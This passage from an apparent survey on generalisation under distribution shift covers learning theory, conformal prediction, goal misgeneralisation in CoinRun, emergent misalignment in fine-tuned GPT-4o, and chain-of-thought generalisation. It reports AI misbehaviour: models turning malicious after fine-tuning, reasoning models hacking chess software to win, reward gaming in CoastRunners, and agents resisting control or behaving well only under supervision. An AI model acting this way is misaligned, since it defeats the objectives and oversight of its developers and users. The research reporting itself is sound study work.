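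This doesn't work if the boundary is so far from the origin that all the training labels are the same, because the learner can then infer almost nothing about the boundary's direction. Instead, the learner compares the averages of low-degree products of the inputs under P and Q. If these averages match closely enough, few of Q's inputs can lie far out in any direction, so the learner can safely give every input the same label.

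| Halfspaces | Inputs under P | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary through the origin, imperfect rules allowed | Log-concave (a family that includes the normal), standardised | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Any boundary, a perfect rule exists | Standard normal | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any boundary, imperfect rules allowed | Standard normal | d^Õ(1/ε²) |

The notation O hides constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithmic ones. Without these factors, the last two running times are about 40,000 and 10^200 steps for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Some other classes, such as convex sets, provably require time exponential in d, although ordinary learning of them is faster.

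### Shift multiaccuracy

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) improves the guarantee for imperfect rules. It starts from a version of the Ben-David bound that replaces d/2 with disc(h), the largest increase from P to Q in how often a classifier h disagrees with any one rule in the class. Training can reduce R_P(h) to about opt, which makes the bound about opt + λ + disc(h). When P and Q are identical, disc(h) is 0 and λ is 2 × opt, so the bound is three times the lowest possible error in the class.

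Stavropoulos replaces the training error with a different objective. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

SMAE(h) = max over f in H of [D_Q(h, f) − R_P(f)],

where D_Q(h, f) is again the probability under Q that h and f give different answers. A learner can estimate it from labelled examples of P and unlabelled inputs from Q. Let f* be the rule with the smallest joint error. As in the proof of the Ben-David bound, R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(f*) + D_Q(h, f*), and the definition of SMAE makes D_Q(h, f*) at most R_P(f*) + SMAE(h). Since R_P(f*) + R_Q(f*) = λ,

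R_Q(h) ≤ λ + SMAE(h).

Known algorithms can find a classifier, possibly randomised, whose SMAE is at most disc(h) + ε. The bound then becomes λ + disc(h) + ε, without the opt term.

For example, suppose the inputs are uninformative, 90% of the labels under P are 1, and the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Ordinary training picks "always 1", which has a shift multiaccuracy error of 10%. Answering 1 with 90% probability, independently of the input, reduces this error to 0.

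| Labels under Q | λ | Error of "always 1" | Error of the random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 90% are 1 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| All 0 | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The random rule's error never exceeds λ, while the error of "always 1" can exceed λ by opt, or 10 points. But the random rule does better only if most labels under Q are 0. The new objective therefore improves the worst-case guarantee but may increase the error when little has changed.

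The learner's data are the same in all three rows, yet λ ranges from 10% to 90%. Because λ, unlike shift multiaccuracy, cannot be observed, a learner that accepts Q still has no numerical limit on its error without an assumption about Q's labels.

Stavropoulos also redefines soundness in testable learning as a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε. For halfspaces with normal inputs, he proves that algorithms that use data only through approximate averages need time d^Ω(1/ε) to meet this definition, where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. The previous lower bound for testable learning had an exponent of only about log(1/ε).

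The proof uses the case where P and Q are the same. In that case, a predictor that meets the new definition can be converted into an ordinary learner whose error is within about √ε of opt. An ordinary learner is known to need time d^Ω(1/ε²) to come within ε of opt, and replacing ε with √ε gives the new limit of d^Ω(1/ε). The older definition allowed an error of 3 × opt in this case, which is too loose for the argument, so the new limit does not prove that the older task is equally hard. The new limit is also far below the running time of the best known algorithm, d^Õ(1/ε²).

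### Conformal prediction

A model can also give a less precise answer instead of declining. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a range, or a set of labels, that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest error on those cases as the margin on each side of a new prediction. The guarantee needs no assumption about the model, but the new case must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that applying importance weights to the held-out errors restores the guarantee under covariate shift. In their test on the noise of aircraft wing sections, ranges with a 90% target contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the 82.2% to 90.8% with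 the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

Q's support must lie inside P's, as with any importance weighting. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the exact guarantee no longer holds when the user has to estimate the weights. If the new case has a weight of 20 and each of the 99 held-out cases has a weight of 1, the method returns an infinite range, which amounts to declining. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases, so coverage can be lower for the particular set a user has. Weighting cannot correct a change in how labels or the model's answers depend on the inputs. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attacker who shows a model a transcript of its peers' answers before it responds. The questions are the same as in the held-out cases, so every weight is 1 and the range does not change, even though the model's answers have changed.

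## Learned goals in unfamiliar situations (from 2021)

A classifier fails on unfamiliar cases by giving wrong answers, but an agent that acts over many steps can also fail by using its skills for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation.

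### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to earn more. Langosco and colleagues used this method to train a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The network earned a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random place, the network still dealt capably with enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

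"Reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the training data don't favour either goal. Similarly, the pictures of stars and moons didn't favour either shape or position.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more often than a program that simply kept moving or jumping to the right, which collected it in 55.5% because the coin often lay in its path. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* puts the trained agent's rate on training levels at about 95%. The coin may have had a slight influence, since the agents in the original experiment missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

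The agent's behaviour on ordinary levels also fits a third goal, reaching the wall. To check this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

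More varied training helps if it separates the possible goals. When just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent collected it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent relied on location unless the training positions covered a fairly large area.

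Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's method, which uses unlabelled images from the new levels to construct two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then chooses between them. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. This is well short of 95%, but the approach is sensible because a single human choice could settle which goal was meant when the training data could not.

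### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models have surprised researchers in the opposite way, with training on one narrow task changing behaviour on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished models further on a small, specialised dataset. It had 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

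The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the answers were clearly malicious, including one proposing that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning almost never gave such answers. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result.

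The effect of fine-tuning depends on the content of the examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Bad advice caused broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Rates of misalignment differ greatly between experiments. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found misaligned answers more than 40% of the time in a small open model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where the training data also included ordinary conversations, five of six fine-tuned models showed almost no effect and the sixth had a rate of 18%.

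As in CoinRun, more than one rule fits the training data. A model can learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or to give harmful answers whatever the question. Wang and colleagues think the second rule is easy to learn because the model already has most of it. They used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into about two million features, and found a feature they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of training on insecure code.

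Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the fine-tuning data, and they reject the idea that the models switch to an evil persona. They measured how far 822 prompts were from that data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer of each network. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how misaligned its answers become.

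The two explanations are partly compatible. A feature from earlier training may produce the harmful answers, while similarity to the fine-tuning data determines which prompts activate it. This is the best account so far, but there may be no single feature common to all cases. Li and colleagues found that the internal changes behind misaligned answers were similar in models fine-tuned on medical and financial advice, but almost unrelated to those in a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

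Some results also depend on superficial properties of the data. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the same content in another format, such as bad medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment rates by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first reversed misalignment with only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

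### Does imperfect training lead to failure?

Maier and colleagues argue that a gap between what developers want and what a model does is unavoidable, and that strong optimisation can make it catastrophic. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are never all zero, so no trained model fully satisfies its objective.
2. The objective is only a proxy for what the developers want, because nobody can write human preferences as an exact function.
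3. Under strong optimisation, a proxy can stop tracking the true goal or even turn against it. This is known as Goodhart's law.
4. Staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding correction are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent with the wrong goal would tend to resist control.

They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of models.

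The first step is true but establishes little, because a model that errs once in a billion cases also fails to satisfy its objective exactly. The three errors have no fixed minimum size. Maier and colleagues accept that a model may do roughly what its developers intended in many situations. Their argument depends on which models optimisation selects. A model can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong, and a stronger search finds more models of both kinds.

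Maier and colleagues cite theorems about the models with the highest scores, where a model's score is its true value plus an error. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, optimising the score keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

Suppose a developer trains some models, whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and keeps the one with the highest score. In one case, every score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, 999 models in 1,000 have a score equal to their true value, and the remaining one exploits a loophole to score 10, although its true value is −10. The table gives the expected true value of the chosen model.

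| Number of candidates | Normal errors | Rare loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −10.0 |

The score with loopholes does better than the one without on the usual measures. Its average squared error is 0.4 instead of 1, and its correlation with the true value is 0.82 instead of 0.71. A developer who trained 100 candidates would have about a 10% chance of seeing any loophole. This is the strongest part of Maier and colleagues' case, because good average performance does not show where optimisation starts to do harm.

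In the column with normal errors, though, every score is wrong and more optimisation still helps. The first two steps of the argument apply equally to both columns, so neither step can be used to tell which column describes real systems. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions and that nobody can measure the relevant extremes in advance. They still consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out.

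That inference is weak as a general rule, since many small, independent errors add up to a roughly normal distribution. But loopholes are not errors of that kind, and they do occur. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race. Reasoning models instructed to beat a strong chess program often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Developers can close only the loopholes they notice, and doing so changes the proxy, which the theorems assume is fixed.

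The fourth step is an additional assumption, and Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who dispute it. Their proposed limit on optimisation is also hard to set if nobody can locate the breaking point. They would reply that a safety margin of unknown size is better than none when the loss of control may be irreversible. That is a reasonable case for caution, but it does not prove that continued optimisation leads to failure. Limiting optimisation would not have solved the problem in CoinRun, because both goals satisfied the training objective equally well.

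### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, and that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that a causal model can be recovered from an agent's decisions under many shifts, but this observer may have data from only one environment.

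One example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of them do well under treatment A, and half of them (20% of all patients) do well under B. The system must then treat people who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The training data do not show how the other 60% would respond, so the system's model may predict that all of them do well or that none do. Its predicted success rate can be anywhere from 40% to 100% for A and from 20% to 80% for B.

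Two models can both fit all the training data even though one predicts 80% for A and 20% for B, and the other predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. An agent using the first would choose A and an agent using the second would choose B, although their past behaviour could be identical.

The theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the condition for ruling out B is

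p_A − p_B − (1 − h) > 0,

where h is the share of training patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and p_A and p_B are the shares who had it and did well under each treatment. Here the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out B. If h were 90%, p_A 80% and p_B 20%, it would be 0.5. The agent would then certainly reject B, because A would succeed at least 80% of the time and B at most 30%.

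Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of choices it might make. But if the agent knows that certain variables will behave differently and doesn't know how, no amount of past behaviour lets the observer rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions to allow that the agent might pursue a substitute for the intended utility, as in CoinRun. If at least 90% of good outcomes also count as good under the substitute, the guaranteed minimum for A's advantage over B in the original example falls from −40 to −64 percentage points. If nothing is known about how the substitute relates to the intended utility, the agent's behaviour gives no information. These limits apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. Knowing the causal structure can tighten them, and so could a trial of the second drug on a few patients.

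### Safety failures as distribution shift

Plaut proposes treating many AI safety failures as failures under distribution shift. Developers would not normally deploy a system they had seen do harm in training, so harm in use probably comes from some difference between training and deployment. One example is a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Another is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a language model's refusals.

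Plaut extends this to systems that behave well only under supervision, treating the end of supervision as the distribution shift. Researchers can then study whether good behaviour continues after supervision ends, and they don't need to define the system's "true goal" first. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence about how it will behave in use.

Plaut grants several exceptions. Some faults were already present in training, but developers accepted them or missed them because they were rare. A fault that affects one case in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, yet it would occur about ten times in a million uses even without any shift. Agents that are each safe alone can also cause harm when they interact, and privacy problems have little to do with shift. The CoastRunners agent is another exception, because it was already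 circling for rewards in training.

No one can train an agent on every possible situation, so Plaut recommends that agents detect unfamiliar ones and then ask for help or act cautiously. A robot that has learned to make coffee only on clear worktops has no information about whether breaking a vase is bad, but it could find out by asking.

Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by letting the agent hand control to a mentor. Two simple rules worked best: asking for help when the network gave no action a high probability, and asking at random with a fixed chance at each step. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than picking random levels in which to ask, perhaps because moving the coin changes the picture so little. Asking at random at each step works because an agent stuck at the wall eventually asks, and waiting there does no harm. As Plaut points out, it would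 be much less useful if pursuing the wrong goal did damage before help arrived.

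## Language models on longer and recombined problems (from 2023)

A language model learns by next-token prediction. It estimates the probability of each possible next token in a text, and training adjusts it to give a high probability to the token that follows. To answer a question, the model generates one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to do this well.

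Writing out the steps can help a model solve problems unlike any in its training data. The model may never have seen two particular ten-digit numbers multiplied, but it has seen every kind of step in the calculation, such as multiplying 7 by 8 and adding a carried 3. The deployment distribution Q then differs from P only in how many steps a problem has or how they fit together. Solving longer problems than those in training is called length generalisation, and solving problems that combine familiar steps in new ways is called compositional generalisation.

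In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 and other models became much less accurate at tasks such as multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps grew. That year, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on how common the task and its answer were. For example, GPT-4 was better at decoding a simple cipher when the hidden message was a likely sentence, although the procedure is the same for an unlikely one. *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did worse at finding the shortest path through a network as the path got longer.

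Newer models can solve much longer problems. No 2023 model could have produced the computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Such checking allows much longer chains of steps.

### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. The first model solves half of its problems when they have 69 steps, and the second when they have 693, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can solve problems about ten times as long with the same success rate.

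This calculation assumes that errors are independent across steps, that late steps are as easy as early ones, that a single wrong step always spoils the answer, and that no mistake is caught. The last assumption no longer holds if each step is checked. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes each rejected step until one passes. The error rate per accepted step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, a longer chain takes more attempts but is no less reliable.

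Repetition can also help. If the model does each step three times and takes the majority answer, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.97%, and the chance of getting 100 steps right is 97%. But this requires the three attempts to fail independently. If the model has learned a wrong rule, all three will usually give the same wrong answer.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on a set of mathematics problems and found that they often reached the correct solution early, then abandoned it while rechecking their work. Their attempts at self-correction also frequently compounded early mistakes.

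### A bound for unseen combinations

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove an error bound that does not assume independent errors. The model has learned only from examples of single steps and must then solve a problem with T steps, without having seen a complete solution to any such problem. The argument concerns the first step that the model gets wrong:

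- All the earlier steps were right, so the model is working from a correct intermediate state, as it did in training.
- The chance that the first error occurs at step i is therefore at most the model's error rate for step i on correct states.
- Adding these chances over all the steps limits the chance of any error.

If each of 100 steps has an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one error is at most 10%, close to the 9.5% that independent errors would give. At an error rate of 1% per step, this upper limit rises to 100%, which rules nothing out.

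The theorem itself uses the logarithmic loss with which developers train language models. Let R_i be the average loss per token at step i, k the number of tokens in each step, and B the largest loss that one token can have. Then

loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk/log 2) × (R_1 + … + R_T).

The factor k/log 2 converts losses into error rates. The model outputs its most probable token, so if that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most 1/2 and a loss of at least log 2. Averaged over k tokens, a wrong step has a loss of at least (log 2)/k. The whole factor does not depend on T, but it can be large. With ten tokens per step and probabilities below 1% counted as 1% in the loss, it is about 66.

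The theorem has these conditions:

- At each step, the text that the model sees contains everything it needs for that step.
- The states along a correct solution have the same distributions as the single-step training examples.
- Each state has one right continuation, and the model always outputs its most probable token.

If the second condition fails, each step adds a term to the bound equal to the largest difference in loss between the two distributions for any model in the class. This term resembles the divergence in the Ben-David bound. The theorem also does not cover reinforcement learning or methods that search among several solutions.

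Liang and colleagues construct a task in which the error on the final answer grows in proportion to the sum over steps, so the sum is unavoidable in general. With n training examples for each of T steps, the learner's excess error over the best model in its class, summed over the steps, grows as √(T/n). They prove that no better rate is possible in general for a learner that minimises its training error. This rate depends on using one network for every step; if a separate model learned each step, the usual analysis would give T/√n. For 100 steps and 10,000 examples of each, the two rates give 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants.

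They tested the theory with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on strings of six symbols. Each problem lists operations such as reversing the string or removing duplicates, and the model has to apply them in order. The table gives accuracy by the number of operations.

| Training data | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Chains of three, written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
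| Chains of three and five, written steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Chains of three, final answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Written steps clearly help, but each step must have become harder in longer chains. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, the model in the first row would have solved 0.918³, or 77%, of the nine-operation problems, but it solved 22%. The model in the second row would have solved 98%, but it solved 79%. One likely reason is that each state includes the list of operations still to do, and in a nine-operation problem that list starts out longer than any in training. The second condition of the theorem then fails, even though every operation is familiar.

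The model handled new combinations better than new lengths. In one test, its training data included chains of three and five operations, but one operation appeared only by itself. The model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-operation problems, depending on which operation was isolated. Removing the list of remaining operations and the current input from the written steps lowered average accuracy on seven-operation problems from 85% to 68%.

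### Why seeing less can help

A written solution may contain everything the model needs along with things it should ignore. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of training on the same worked solutions. A standard model reads the whole solution so far. A recursive model starts a fresh text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, it would open a separate text for double(2), receive 4, and then continue with the rest of the problem.

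On cases from P, the standard model has almost no disadvantage compared with the recursive model. It can work out which part of the text belongs to the current subproblem and then apply the same rule. This lengthens the description of the rule by at most a constant factor, and bounds based on description length grow by about the same factor.

Outside P, the extra text can matter much more. Suppose that in every training example, a number returned by an inner subproblem equals the final answer. Copying that number is a shorter rule than doing the calculation, so a learner with a simplicity bias will learn to copy it. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the standard model finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. Then there is at least one subproblem that the model continues correctly within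 a training solution but incorrectly when given the subproblem alone.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the short rule gave the same output for each training subproblem with and without the surrounding text. One could then apply it to the subproblem alone and still fit all the training data. That would make it shorter than the shortest rule that fits the data using only the subproblem, which is impossible.

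A recursive model cannot make this mistake because it receives each subproblem without the surrounding text. If it solves a subproblem correctly in training, it will solve the same subproblem correctly within any larger problem, though it may still fail on new subproblems.

The researchers trained six-layer networks of both kinds to evaluate expressions like the one above. The training solutions had at most 595 tokens when written out in full.

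| Length of the full solution, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Standard model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Because the answers are single digits, the standard model's accuracy was soon no better than guessing. This experiment does not prove that the model had learned a shortcut, because it also had to read texts longer than any in its training. The recursive model's texts mostly stayed short, and its accuracy fell most in the last row, where some of its texts were also longer than those in training.

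A second experiment does identify shortcuts. The researchers planted six different patterns that predicted the answer in training but not in the test, such as a copyable number or whether the answer came at an odd or even position. All six were visible only in the full text. The standard model was right on 0.3% to 14.7% of test problems, and 70% to 99% of its answers matched the planted pattern. The recursive model was right at least 86% of the time. The researchers designed these patterns to be invisible to the recursive model, so the results do not show how often such shortcuts occur in ordinary text.

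Isolating subproblems also requires knowing where each one begins and what information it needs. The training solutions here marked those boundaries exactly. If a boundary is wrong, the model may lose information it needs, as happened when Liang and colleagues removed part of the state.

### New maps and longer routes

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, test new maps and longer routes separately. They trained eight-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. The networks first trained on random walks on every map, including the test maps, and so learned which points were connected. They then learned shortest routes on only one map. They had to give each route as a series of compass directions, without intermediate reasoning.

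On the test maps, the networks found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when that route was no longer than the routes in training. They did much worse on longer routes, even on the training map. To find out why, the researchers split each long route into two halves that were within the training lengths, and tested the network on each half as well.

| Result | Routes of 21 to 30 steps | Routes of 31 to 40 steps |
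|---|---|---|
| A given half is right | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves are right | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| The whole route is right when both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| The whole route is right | 77.4% | 53.0% |

Errors on the two halves compound, as in the simple calculation, but this explains only a fall in accuracy to about 80% on the longest routes. Most of the remaining loss occurred on routes where the network could solve each half separately but not the whole route. As in the experiment with strings, accuracy fell faster than constant error rates would predict.

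Success on routes of length 30 rose to nearly 90% when routes of length 32 or 34 made up about 1% of the training data. Adding many more routes of length 22 or 24 helped little, and adding routes of length 80 made performance worse. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best network trained on worked examples. Generating ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy at every length, but accuracy still declined as routes got longer.

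The choice of examples also affected success on new maps. With a small training budget, training on one solution to each of many questions gave 94% success, while training on 32 solutions to each of fewer questions gave 82%. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, on about 1,000 solutions to one category of math problem. Training on problems that covered many combinations of operations raised accuracy from 70% to 82%, while training on several solutions to fewer problems raised it only to 72%.

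Varied training can even make a network outperform the optimal predictor for P on new tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from 50 examples in the prompt. Each rule was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a set angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on rules inside the training region. When it was larger, they did about equally well on every rule, even those pointing almost opposite to the fixed direction. The optimal predictor for P always estimates a rule inside the training region, because it gives all other rules zero probability.

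The networks needed to train on most of the possible rules before they could handle the rest, so the result is less surprising than the angle makes it seem. In ten dimensions, directions within 120 degrees of a fixed one make up about 94% of all directions, and those within 90 degrees make up half. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135 degrees, which covers more than 99%.

### Losing a learned strategy

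A model can also learn a good method but fail to use it on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to run functions backwards. The model is given an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and must find several inputs that produce that output.

Suppose a function replaces each digit of a number with its remainder after division by 5. The output 13 could come from 13, 18, 63 or 68. A solver can derive these inputs from the two possible sources of each output digit, or guess whole strings and test them. Going from five output digits to ten doubles the time derivation takes, but lowers the chance that a guess succeeds from about one in 3,000 to about one in ten million.

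The training problems had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two solutions. On similar problems with new functions, the model used derivation 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was having to find more solutions. On three harder tests, with longer outputs or with functions that change the length of the string, it used derivation less than half the time. On the length-changing functions, accuracy fell to 6%. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it reached its token limit.

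The model's strategy seems to have depended on the general appearance of the problem. A simple classifier could predict the strategy better than chance from the model's internal activity at the start of its reasoning, before the model had written anything about the function.

Pang and Wang then trained another model on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with exactly one solution. This model used derivation nearly twice as often on the harder tests and was much more accurate, even though the added problems resembled the tests less than the original ones did. When three quarters of the problems had one solution, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate, because it had less practice at finding several answers. As in CoinRun, performance on the original training problems did not determine what the model would do on different ones.

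### Tests of frontier models

The networks in these experiments are small, and most learned one artificial task. Large general-purpose models have seen far more varied data, some of which may overlap with the tests. Researchers therefore measure these models' generalisation with problems whose difficulty or familiarity they can control.

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models a short puzzle: if Alice has some number of brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers varied only the numbers, and asked each version 60 times with each style of prompt. GPT-4 almost always answered correctly when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother.

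The models could answer related questions about the same families, such as how many girls there were in total, so they could parse the wording and do the arithmetic. On the versions with low accuracy, the most common answer was wrong, so taking a majority vote would have made GPT-4 wrong more often.

In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) later found that reasoning models did clearly better, but that their accuracy still varied strongly between equivalent versions of a problem. The reasoning models they name, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, were about two years old by the end of 2026, so newer ones may not have this weakness.

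OMEGA varies the difficulty of problems instead. Its 40 problem generators produce harder versions of the same task, such as counting rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure instead of an eight-sided one. The accuracy of the leading models of 2025 fell to almost zero on the hardest versions. Some of these failures occurred because the models avoided tedious calculations, not because they made arithmetic errors. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen models on easier versions. The training helped considerably with harder versions of the same task, only a little with problems that combined two separately learned skills, and hardly at all with problems that needed a different method.

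*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The models had to solve them in five obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt. In Befunge-98, a program is a two-dimensional grid of symbols, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. The table gives the best result for each language across all models and prompting methods, and the number of GitHub projects tagged with that language.

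| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Error messages from the language's interpreter helped more. With up to five attempts and this feedback, GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 80 problems in Befunge-98, compared with two without feedback or examples.

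Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity, but their test cannot separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The inventors of these languages deliberately made them awkward, so even a programmer who knew them well would take much longer than in Python. Accuracy also does not rise with the number of projects in a language, since the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace, which has more projects. A fairer test of unfamiliarity would use a newly invented language as convenient as Python.

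The kinds of error are some evidence that the models lacked knowledge of the rarer languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid code, though many gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs could not run because they broke the rules of the language, even though those rules were in the prompt. The models also had to write every program directly, whereas a programmer with a computer might first write a translator from Python, which would turn the unfamiliar problem into a familiar one.

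## What AI-made mathematics shows about going beyond training data (from 2025)

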